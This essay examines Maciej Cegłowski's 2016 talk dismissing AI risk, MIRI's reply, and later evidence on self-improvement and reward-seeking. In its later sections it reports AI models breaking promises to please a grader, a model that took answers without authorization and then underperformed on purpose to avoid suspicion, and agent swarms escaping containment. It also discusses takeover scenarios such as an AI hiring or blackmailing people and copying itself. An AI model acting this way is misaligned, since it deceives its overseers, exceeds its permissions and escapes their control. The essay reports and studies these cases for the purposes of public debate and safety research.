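# Maciej Cegłowski: the 2016 talk against AI-risk arguments, and Tech Solidarity

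## Cegłowski, the 2016 talk and the argument it attacks

Maciej Cegłowski is a Polish-American web developer and essayist who was born in Warsaw in 1975 and lives in San Francisco. He owns Pinboard, a paid bookmarking site without advertising, which he started in 2009 after leaving Yahoo. In 2016 he was still its only full-time employee. He also writes the blog Idle Words, mostly about travel and food. Between 2013 and 2017 he gave a series of conference talks criticizing the web industry. He often criticized advertising because it gives the sites that depend on it a reason to watch their users, and he compared the resulting stores of personal data with the archives of the communist secret police in Central Europe.

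In October 2016, Cegłowski gave a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". It attacks the AI-risk argument, which says that a superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond human ability in nearly every field, could by default destroy or disempower humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument in a 2014 book. Cegłowski calls the worry "AI alarmism". He thinks the alarmists are wrong about machines and that their belief is bad for them and for the industry they run. A month after the talk, he founded Tech Solidarity, a series of meetups to organize tech workers.

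### The view before the talk

On June 26, 2016, Cegłowski presented a theory about why programmers fear superintelligence, before he had published a case against the fear. He spoke for ten minutes on a conference panel in Berkeley, to an audience of social scientists. The other panelists included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

*The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), the text of those remarks published on Idle Words, starts with how programmers learn their trade. They work on systems that other people designed, which they can always understand once they find the right abstraction. Success at this leads them to believe that a clever person can understand any system from first principles, without training. Cegłowski calls it "a category error" to approach the world as a software problem, and he traces several habits to this error. Programmers look for one global solution when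 a local repair would do. They put off helping anyone until they have as much leverage as possible, which in practice means making themselves comfortable first. They also want control without accountability, and he says machine learning suits them because a company can pass off a biased decision as the output of neutral mathematics.

Cegłowski presented superintelligence as the dark side of that wish for control, because a machine that takes over is a programmer's ultimate loss of control. "We obsess over these fake problems while creating some real ones," he told the panel, and the real one he had in mind was surveillance. One presidential candidate had promised to deport eleven million undocumented immigrants. Cegłowski asked the audience to imagine the FBI doing this by subpoenaing Facebook for data on every user born abroad. He wanted legal limits on what data anyone may store or sell,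 and he wanted programmers to accept that such questions are settled through politics.

This explains why a programmer might believe in superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think the belief is false. To give one, Cegłowski needed arguments about machines, which he offered four months later.

### Six premises and a joke-telling robot

Cegłowski gave the 45-minute talk at Web Camp Zagreb, a web developers' conference in Croatia, on October 29, 2016, and published his text of it on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He opened with the physicists who were preparing to test the first atomic bomb in 1945. Somebody asked whether the test could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei, forced together hard enough, fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electronvolts. If that energy made further nuclei fuse, the reaction would sustain itself. Physicists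 at Los Alamos analyzed the question and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

Cegłowski went on to say that machine intelligence also carries a risk of a runaway reaction. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a calculation settled the matter in 1945 and nobody has such a calculation for minds. Cegłowski partly concedes this near the end of the talk, where he likens today's understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. A commenter called smaudet made the same point, writing "Today, we don't have those numbers" in a thread that thoughtpeddler (2026) started under the talk's title on Hacker News, a link-sharing forum popular with programmers.

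Cegłowski then lists six premises that Bostrom's argument needs.

1. Thinking minds exist. Every human brain is proof that matter can think.
2. The brain is ordinary matter. With enough knowledge and technology, people could copy its structure and reproduce its behavior in electronics. Cegłowski names the physicist Roger Penrose, who suspects that something extra happens in the brain at the quantum level, as a person who would object. Some religious believers would too.
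3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Evolution produced the cheetah and had no direct path to the motorcycle, but it produced people, who built one. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a human or sixty thousand times as smart. Nobody knows.
4. Computers can still become far smaller and faster. This concerns physical limits only, so it survives if chipmakers slow down for economic reasons.
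5. An artificial mind would work on the time scale of electronics, in microseconds rather than hours. It could redesign itself and move into the new version without going through childhood and college again.
6. Whatever goals an AI has, it will want to improve itself. Recursive self-improvement is an AI improving its own design, so that each version is better at making the next.

The argument is that if matter can think and a brain is ordinary matter, people could in principle build a thinking machine. If intelligence can exceed the human level and hardware can still improve, a machine could be smarter than its makers. Once it is as good as they are at designing machines, it can design the next version without them. Because it works at electronic speed, new versions follow quickly until they reach some natural limit, perhaps far above the human level. The idea predates *Superintelligence*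 (Bostrom, 2014), which quotes the mathematician I. J. Good. Good wrote in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at all such activities would design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Cegłowski illustrates the argument with a robot built to be funny. Every day a team rewrites its software, and it tells them a joke. The early jokes are feeble (what's grey and can't swim? A castle). The jokes improve, the robot gets smarter, and the designers begin to take its advice on its own redesign. Then they go home for a weekend, and the robot recompiles itself repeatedly, working mainly on the part of itself that is good at optimizing. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived. The researchers die laughing at its greeting, and everyone else who talks to it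 dies laughing too. A few people manage to send it a plea to stop. The robot explains that it doesn't care whether people live or die, since its goal is just to be funny, and then builds spaceships to find other species to amuse.

Cegłowski calls the story a caricature and says he tells it to "vaccinate" his listeners. It is a fair caricature in one respect that matters. The robot never malfunctions and never turns malicious. Its goal on Monday is the goal it had on Friday, and only its ability has changed. (Bostrom's book has a real joke-writing program in it, whose puns children reportedly enjoyed.)

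### What Bostrom claims

The six premises support the idea of a very capable machine, but none of them implies that it would be dangerous. Cegłowski introduces the danger afterwards, almost as an aside, when he explains that without careful tuning there is no reason to expect an AI's values to resemble ours. Bostrom's argument depends heavily on this step, which has two parts.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the first part the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning whatever the agent ultimately pursues. A very intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count grains of sand, compute digits of pi, or make paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not make it easy to give a machine any particular goal, least of all one that respects human values.

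The second part concerns instrumental subgoals, which are useful for many different final goals. An agent that stays switched on can keep working toward its goal, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival. Better technology and more resources help with nearly any goal. Together, the two parts imply that the paperclip machine threatens people without any ill will, because people are made of usable matter and might also get in its way. Giving the machine a modest goal doesn't obviously remove the threat. Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could go on gathering resources to keep checking that there really were 32, as long as no other action served its goal better.

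Cegłowski's summary contains several errors. The smallest is that he told his 2016 audience Bostrom had published the book "last year", when it came out in 2014.

He also presents Bostrom as arguing that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable" given modest assumptions. Bostrom's argument in the book does not depend on inevitability. He writes that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew it had only "a moderately small probability", and that they do not know this. To answer him, a critic would have to show that the chance of an explosion is small enough to ignore, not just that it might never happen.

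Cegłowski also brings in sentience, the capacity to feel. In his telling, the paperclip machine "becomes sentient" before it starts improving itself, and so does the program that secretly prepares a takeover. Bostrom's argument doesn't require sentience, so doubting that machines will ever be conscious doesn't weaken it. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he allows for systems so alien that they have nothing clearly corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

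Cegłowski's most consequential departure from Bostrom is in the sixth premise, that an AI with any goals at all is "going to want to be a better AI". Bostrom expects self-improvement to be a useful subgoal for "many types of intelligent agent", so a single unambitious genius would refute Cegłowski's version but not Bostrom's. Bostrom also discusses exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may have little need of its own intelligence, thinking better takes time and effort that might not be worthwhile, and some goals include staying ignorant of something. In a footnote, he describes the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. He thinks the pull toward self-improvement would be very strong only in the special case of an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

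Some of this is to be expected when summarizing a book in a few minutes for an audience of web developers. But the book contains a careful version of the argument, which Cegłowski could have attacked. Miles Brundage, who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, thought it clearer and more rigorous than anything earlier on the subject and called it a must-read for anyone interested in the long-term future (Brundage 2015).

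### Visitors in robes

Cegłowski makes a confession between the premises and his objections. In his twenties he lived in rural Vermont and often drove home through the forest at night, listening to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he is an "incredibly persuadable person", and he says AI scenarios give him the same feeling.

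Cegłowski took his name for the remedy, "epistemic learned helplessness", from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander used to read crackpot histories of the ancient world and find each one convincing, then find the rebuttal convincing too. Since the histories contradicted one another, he decided that his feeling of conviction was a poor guide to the truth.

This leads Cegłowski to the distinction between the inside view and the outside view, which organizes the rest of the talk. In his example, people in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. You can take the inside view and judge the claim by the merits of the arguments for it. You ask how they know, talk for an hour, and can't find a flaw in their reasoning. Or you can take the outside view and judge the claim by what kind of claim it is, who holds it and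 how such claims have usually fared. You notice the beads, the remote compound and the way the visitors speak in unison, and you recognize a cult, however good the arguments were.

The example works because everybody already knows which group the visitors belong to. With AI risk, that is in dispute. One could group it with doomsday prophecies, or with the question about the burning atmosphere, a bizarre idea about the end of the world that very clever people took seriously and that Cegłowski himself calls "a legitimate concern". The physicists ruled it out by working through the problem on its merits.

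Cegłowski's case includes more than the outside view. He gives eleven arguments about machines, then ten about the believers and their effect on the industry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a point-by-point reply.

### Ten years of sharing

A critical discussion of Bostrom's book, published in 2016 on the machine-learning blog Inverse Probability, soon included a link to the talk's transcript. On December 23, 2016, the novelist Cory Doctorow recommended the talk on Boing Boing, a widely read culture and technology blog, as an "expert puncturing" of an idea without evidence behind it. He added his own political argument that the very rich use the story of AI to make a growing gap between winners and losers look natural and even beneficial.

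Hacker News users have discussed the talk several times. A moderator's list in thoughtpeddler's thread shows two discussions in December 2016, one with 580 comments and one with 4. Another in November 2018 drew 248 comments. A new post in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT had made AI a widely discussed subject, got one comment.

Individual bloggers also kept returning to the talk. Roblog's *Superintelligence* (2021) describes reading the transcript "over and over again" since 2016. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published a post on how the world should govern superintelligence. The next day, *Maciej Ceglowski's reassuring arguments*, on Global Nerdy, offered the talk as a reason to think the fuss might be about nothing. A few days later, the Icelandic web developer Bjarnason (2023), in *Superintelligence*, quoted the passage in which Cegłowski calls the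 belief a religion and described it as "still accurate".

The latest round of discussion began on June 1, 2026, when thoughtpeddler posted the link to Hacker News. The thread had 114 points after about six hours. One reader often sends the talk to people who bring up human-level AI. Another went through the arguments one at a time, gave up partway and called it a waste of time. Animats thought both camps of 2016 had failed to foresee the problems that arrived, which were flattery, confident error and square miles of data centers. cjcole objected that Cegłowski lumps everyone alarmed by AI together with believers in a godlike machine, when a person can fear what people will do with AI, such as designing pathogens, without believing in superintelligence.

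Boing Boing covered the talk again a day later, in a short post headlined *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* The post describes Cegłowski's "real worry" as the kind of people the idea attracts, and summarizes Bostrom's case in a single clause.

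## The talk's arguments about machines, the replies and later evidence

Matthew Gray answered the talk in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published on January 13, 2017. MIRI has a stake in the matter, since it exists to work on the danger that Cegłowski dismisses. Gray is polite, and he thinks Cegłowski laid out Bostrom's argument well and got only minor points wrong, such as the idea that every AI would want to improve itself. He then goes through the talk in order and answers each argument in a few paragraphs.

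The eleven arguments about machines overlap considerably, and several use jokes to make a serious point. They raise four doubts: whether intelligence brings power, whether a very smart machine would have dangerous goals, whether it could quickly make itself smarter, and whether people can build such a machine properly. In 2016 nobody could check much of this against working systems, but now people can. The last doubt has held up best, and it is the one that weakens Cegłowski's case.

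### Can intelligence be measured and turned into power?

Cegłowski starts with the term "general intelligence", which people in AI use to mean human-like reasoning, fluency in language, skill at designing AI or the ability to make correct predictions. He particularly distrusts the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that a fast enough mind can simulate any slower one, however different their designs. He argues that since nobody can define intelligence except by pointing to people, nobody knows whether a machine's intelligence can keep increasing. He suggests that the human level might be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter might sink into despair.

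Gray replies that using a vague word is different from changing a word's meaning partway through an argument, and that he knows of no place where Bostrom does the latter. The claim also holds without the phrase. People build submarines and particle accelerators with abilities that evolved for other purposes, and no brain has a separate module for marine engineering, so some problem-solving abilities must be very general.

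Cegłowski was right that measurement is hard. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each added unit means the same amount of increase. Without such a scale, a statement like "AI is improving exponentially" describes scores on a particular test and may not describe the underlying ability. But the AI-risk argument doesn't depend on one. A machine that is better than people at finding holes in software is a problem for them even if nobody can say how many units better it is.

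He was also right that intelligence is less uniform than processor speed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers counted only consistent success, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. (The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had already stumbled on it, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy things in general.)

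The AI company Elorian found similar failures with a visual test it made with Scale AI. One example in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) is a photograph of library shelves filled with law journals, with the question of whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got this wrong on all three tries. But Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has also contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

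How reassuring this unevenness is depends on the task. Someone using a model to find a flaw in a bank's software can fail ninety-nine times and succeed once, so the model's best performance matters most. Its worst performance matters more in a secret plan with many steps, because a single mistake can expose the plan.

Cegłowski's other arguments in this group are about animals. He says Stephen Hawking could know everything about feline behavior and still be unable to talk a cat into a carrier. An AI would start out in a similar position, he argues, because it would sit on a server without a body and have to get what it wants by talking. Albert Einstein, whom Cegłowski jokingly describes as burly, could try force, but his physics wouldn't help him and the cat would do pretty well. Cegłowski's last example is from the 1930s, when Australian troops with machine guns set out to massacre emus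 and the emus won by scattering into the landscape.

Gray argues that a program doesn't need a body if it has an internet connection. It can trade stocks, send email, make phone calls, rent computing power and copy its own code. It could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to put a cat in a carrier. Gray also argues that cats are a poor stand-in for people, who act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning and so are much easier to persuade, pay or blackmail through text. As for the emus, Gray thinks repeated encounters favor the side that learns, as when people went from fighting rats with clubs and cats to using traps, poison and birth control.

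Cegłowski undercuts his own cat argument. A few minutes later in the talk, he imagines a lazy AI that uses its "powers of hyperpersuasion" to get people to bring it brownies. If the AI can persuade people to do that, they are not behaving like Hawking's cat.

Later events have undercut the picture of a program stuck on a server. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), swarms of AI agents, models that act through software on their own, broke out of containment in the summer of 2026 and disrupted the public internet. Leading firms had built them and often didn't know it was happening. Escaping containment is still far short of beating people who are determined to stop the agents. The emu argument is about that harder contest, and it is still a reminder that the smarter side can sometimes lose.

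### What would a machine want?

Cegłowski rejects the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a brilliant machine could care only about something like paperclips. "Complex minds are likely to have complex motivations," he says, and he suspects this is part of what intelligence means. His example is a cartoon robot that learns its only purpose is to pass butter and stares at its hands in despair. He thinks a real paperclip maximizer would probably write poems about paperclips or get into arguments about them online. He also cites a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft between bong rips.

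Gray separates the goal from the plans that serve it. A corporation that maximizes its net present value has a simple goal and an enormously complicated organization. An agent that ranks plans by how many paperclips they yield will choose to build a factory rather than write a poem, even if a person can make an elaborate case for the poem. A complicated goal wouldn't necessarily make an agent safe either, because it could still disregard people.

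Gray is more sympathetic to the roommate argument. He agrees that people aren't maximizers and takes this as a hint that engineers might be able to build advanced systems with limited ambitions. This would take work, though, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". Companies also make money from systems that solve more problems, and nobody has a comparable reason to build a machine that only plays World of Warcraft.

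In 2016 both men were guessing about systems that didn't exist. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. A model trained this way could learn to do what its developers intend, or it could learn to do whatever gets a high score. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

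In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of a snapshot on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

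A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model became more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded as training went on. This sensitivity also rose on average across 14 other coding evaluations. When the researchers set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the model's preference hardly changed over the run.

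The models tested were research snapshots, not the product customers used, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

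Even so, it weakens the hope that complexity will keep machines harmless. The o3 snapshots were nothing like a paperclip maximizer, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may pursue reward in one setting and not in another. This fairly complicated motivation, which the developers never asked for, still led the model to act against them. Training also left little room for the laziness of Cegłowski's roommate, since a model that did nothing would have scored badly.

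The same paper describes a case that looks like one of Bostrom's instrumental subgoals. Anthropic documented a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without authorization, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model hid what it had done as a means to an end, but one case can't show how common such behavior is.

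### Can AI improve AI?

Cegłowski's 2016 description of AI has held up. He said its successes came from training fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and owed little to radical new algorithms. Large language models were later built in much the same way. He also made a stronger claim, that trained networks are fairly opaque and offer "no place to recursively tweak" them, short of retraining on even more data. He said brains have the same problem. He can't find the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat until he is the greatest neurosurgeon in history, because everything in it connects to everything else.

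Some researchers still share Cegłowski's view that neural networks are opaque. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word post in 2026 that networks are more orderly inside than they look. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center countered that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, as Newsroom America reports.

But a machine can improve itself without understanding its own complicated design. Gray's example is a program that discovers a way to do its arithmetic with less computation. It can patch itself, restart and run faster, or copy its code to make an improved version. His answer about the AI of the time, which needed large amounts of data, is weaker. He mostly says that people should prepare even if smarter-than-human machines are far off, and adds in parentheses that Cegłowski's reading may also be wrong.

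The argument was wrong at least about the tweaking, because people can tweak the work around the network, such as training code and experiments. The evaluation group METR tested this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, but in it the better AI gave people more help in making AI training faster.

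METR also tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

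Real work may be messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees in internal use and 41 times longer than those Google sees. Models are also weaker when a computer can't check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found AI progress speeding up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speed-up may not be general.

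The best evidence on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A calculation using models from all developers gave a multiple of only 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

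All this is still very different from Cegłowski's joke-robot story, in which the robot rewrites itself alone over a weekend, on the hardware it already has. At Anthropic, people and AI work together using a great deal of computing power, and doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. An intelligence explosion would require the loop to keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

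Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that METR saw no bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. In his account of the loop, better models supply more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn yields better models. Anthropic's doubling shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't stopped the loop so far. It could do so later, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable". Cegłowski was therefore wrong that there is nowhere to tweak, though he may still be right that self-improvement won't run away.

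Cegłowski's argument from childhood is that even the smartest person is born helpless and needs years among other people. He expects an AI to need a slow upbringing too, since events in the real world take seconds or longer. Gray points out that a machine can have many experiences at once. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for 250 days a year collects 100,000 visits in twenty years. The UK's National Health Service, by Gray's estimate, handles that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of its data would have about fifty thousand years of medical experience.

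This helps with the volume of checking but doesn't shorten the wait for results. If a treatment takes five years to show its effect, a machine monitoring a million patients still needs five years to detect it. It can also take a long time to learn whether a new research direction works, so checking could slow AI research even when the coding is fast.

The last argument in the group uses *Gilligan's Island*, an American sitcom in which a brilliant professor and his fellow castaways never manage to build a boat. Cegłowski says that intelligence belongs to civilizations more than to single minds. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on an island, they would need centuries to make a microchip. Gray accepts the premise but uses it to argue against Cegłowski. A rack of servers could hold villages of Einsteins, all copies of one program, and the rest could have whatever one of them learned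 almost at once. The agent swarms of 2026 show that many copies can at least act together. But the stranded designers also lack a chip factory, and copying code wouldn't produce one. Davidson's worry about computing power is a modern version of this point.

### Can people build anything safely?

Cegłowski calls his remaining argument Slavic pessimism. "We can't even build a secure webcam," he says, so nobody is going to write a flawless moral code on the first attempt for a machine that will rewrite itself thousands of times. His example is Ethereum, a system for putting contracts into software, where a design flaw let someone drain tens of millions of dollars. Even heavily audited code that people have used for years can contain crippling errors.

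All of that is true, but it is an odd thing to say to people who fear superintelligence, because it is much of what they fear. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals could be fatal, and people who can't build anything right will choose the goals carelessly. Cegłowski's argument would reassure someone only if incompetence also kept people from building powerful AI. The webcam is a bad example of that, because it works well enough to sell even though its makers got the security wrong.

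Gray agrees with the pessimism and concludes that designers should avoid any plan that needs perfection. They could give systems limited tasks instead of open-ended goals, make them accept correction, and keep their side effects small. This is sensible, but someone still has to make the limits hold. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behavior may only teach a model what its graders check for. The firms whose agents got loose on the internet presumably meant to contain them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

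Formal verification offers a way to do better with ordinary software. A programmer states exactly what a program must never do, and a computer checks a proof that the program never does it. AI can now write computer-checked proofs of very hard mathematics, and it could use the same skill to write proofs about code, including code for webcams. Formal verification would help less with the moral code, because a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has one for "do what I mean", Cegłowski's summary of what people want from a friendly AI.

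### Gray's five cruxes

Gray ends with five propositions he believes, which he calls cruxes. He says he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of them. Experience since 2017 is more relevant to some of them than to others.

1. **A system can grow in power without growing in benevolence.** The o3 snapshots are good evidence for this. Training that aimed at ability left the model more willing to break a promise when it thought the grader would approve.
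2. **Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.** Models with longer time horizons can finish bigger jobs, which is some support. Other things are rarely equal, though, and finishing a software project is a long way from having power over people.
3. **Self-improvement can feed on itself, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.** METR's evidence supports the feedback but not yet the speed. The time horizon doubles in months, with people still involved and more than one cause at work.
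4. **Companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that roughly maximize the objectives they assign.** Leading firms have built autonomous agents in large numbers. Whether the agents maximize anything is less clear, and Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that the objective an agent pursues may not be the one its developers had in mind.
5. **Empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the human brain, so a general problem solver is easier to build without them.** This is the hardest to judge. The late o3 snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it plainly knew how to keep one. Nobody can tell from that whether it had any restraint of its own.

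## The talk's arguments about the people who worry, and the replies

Cegłowski's ten other arguments are about the people who believe in AI risk. He sees in them grandiosity, religious feeling, a taste for power and a habit of building untestable theories. A believer's vanity can matter to a listener deciding how far to trust the believer, though it has no effect on what a machine will do. If an idea flatters the people who hold it, they might find it convincing whether or not it is true, and then their conviction is poor evidence for it.

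Some of the ten arguments are complaints about harm. Cegłowski thinks believing in AI risk leads rich people to neglect the poor, collect too much data and treat others as pawns. All of that could happen even if Bostrom were right about machines, so it doesn't count against Bostrom's argument. Cegłowski tends to mix these complaints with his reasons for doubting the risk, and Gray, in his reply for MIRI, repeatedly separates the two.

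### The essay behind the distrust

Cegłowski takes his reason for distrusting clever arguments from Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend in business had complained to Alexander that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once someone had proved it to them. Alexander nodded, but a few hours later he decided that this would be a terrible skill to spread. He had been taken in by several crackpot histories, including Immanuel Velikovsky's, that couldn't all be true. One traced Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that finding an argument convincing was little evidence that it was true.

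His conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. To update the odds of a claim on new evidence, you multiply them by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the odds of a strange theory are 1 to 1,000, and a good talker can convince you of true and false theories alike 90% of the time, the ratio is 1, so being convinced shouldn't change the odds. If the talker could still convince you of true theories 90% of the time but of false ones only 9% of the time, the ratio would be 10 and the odds would rise to 1 to 100.

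Cegłowski leaves out how narrowly Alexander applies this. Alexander still trusts his own reason in most cases, and stops trusting it only for carefully built, notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn the helplessness. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that they are "also the only people who can figure out if something basic" is wrong. One reader, celandine13, replied that it isn't so hard to do better. She had been confused about human-level AI, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to AI researchers until she was fairly sure of her view.

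A bigger difficulty in applying the essay's Atlantis example to AI is that AI experts are divided. When Alexander stopped trusting himself on ancient history, he accepted the archaeology professors' view, but AI researchers don't share one view of the risk. In 2017, Gray could already list Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever among those who took it seriously. Deferring to experts therefore leaves someone uncertain about something that might kill them, which doesn't support Cegłowski's dismissal of the risk.

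Some of Bostrom's defenders complained that the talk ignores counterarguments already in print. They doubted that Cegłowski would have given the same talk if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare an answer. Cegłowski asks his audience to accept eleven arguments of his own about machines, and those need to hold up against replies, even though he could say that his aim is to refuse to be drawn into the argument.

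### Oceans of tears

Cegłowski begins his charge of grandiosity with a passage in which Bostrom counts the lives that could exist if humanity's descendants filled the galaxy. Bostrom writes that if one teardrop of joy stood for all the happiness in one such life, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski calls that a heavy thing to lay on a twenty-year-old developer. He also sees a "parlor trick" in it, because multiplying a number that large by a tiny probability can justify almost anything.

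Cegłowski is right to distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a huge number of future lives. If a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^20 future lives, its expected value is 10^20 × 10^-9 = 10^11, or 100 billion lives. That is more than ten times the value of a project certain to save all 8 billion people now alive. But nobody can check a probability of one in a billion, and anyone who wants a higher expected value can imagine more future people.

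The case for worry doesn't depend on counting future people, though. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone alive comes to 800 million expected deaths. Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" for human extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Two months later, he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, both gave grim warnings in Toronto, as Field reported for Forbes Australia in *Sock puppets* (2026). Christiano told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), by takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions, and that you or Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.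 He doesn't fit Cegłowski's picture of a convert well, because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe.

These figures are judgments and could be badly wrong. But a skeptic who cuts Hinton's figure a hundredfold, to 0.1%, is still left with 8 million expected deaths. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues more generally that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes the risk in commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species. The skeptic's 0.1% is ten thousand times higher than that. Price also thinks the objection about tiny probabilities is irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

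Tiny probabilities do come up again when a person asks what to do about the risk. Expected deaths measure the size of a risk, not how much one programmer can reduce it. If an extra researcher lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, that saves eight people on average. That would be a good career, but it doesn't support the conclusion Cegłowski thinks the belief leads to, that working on any other problem is irrational.

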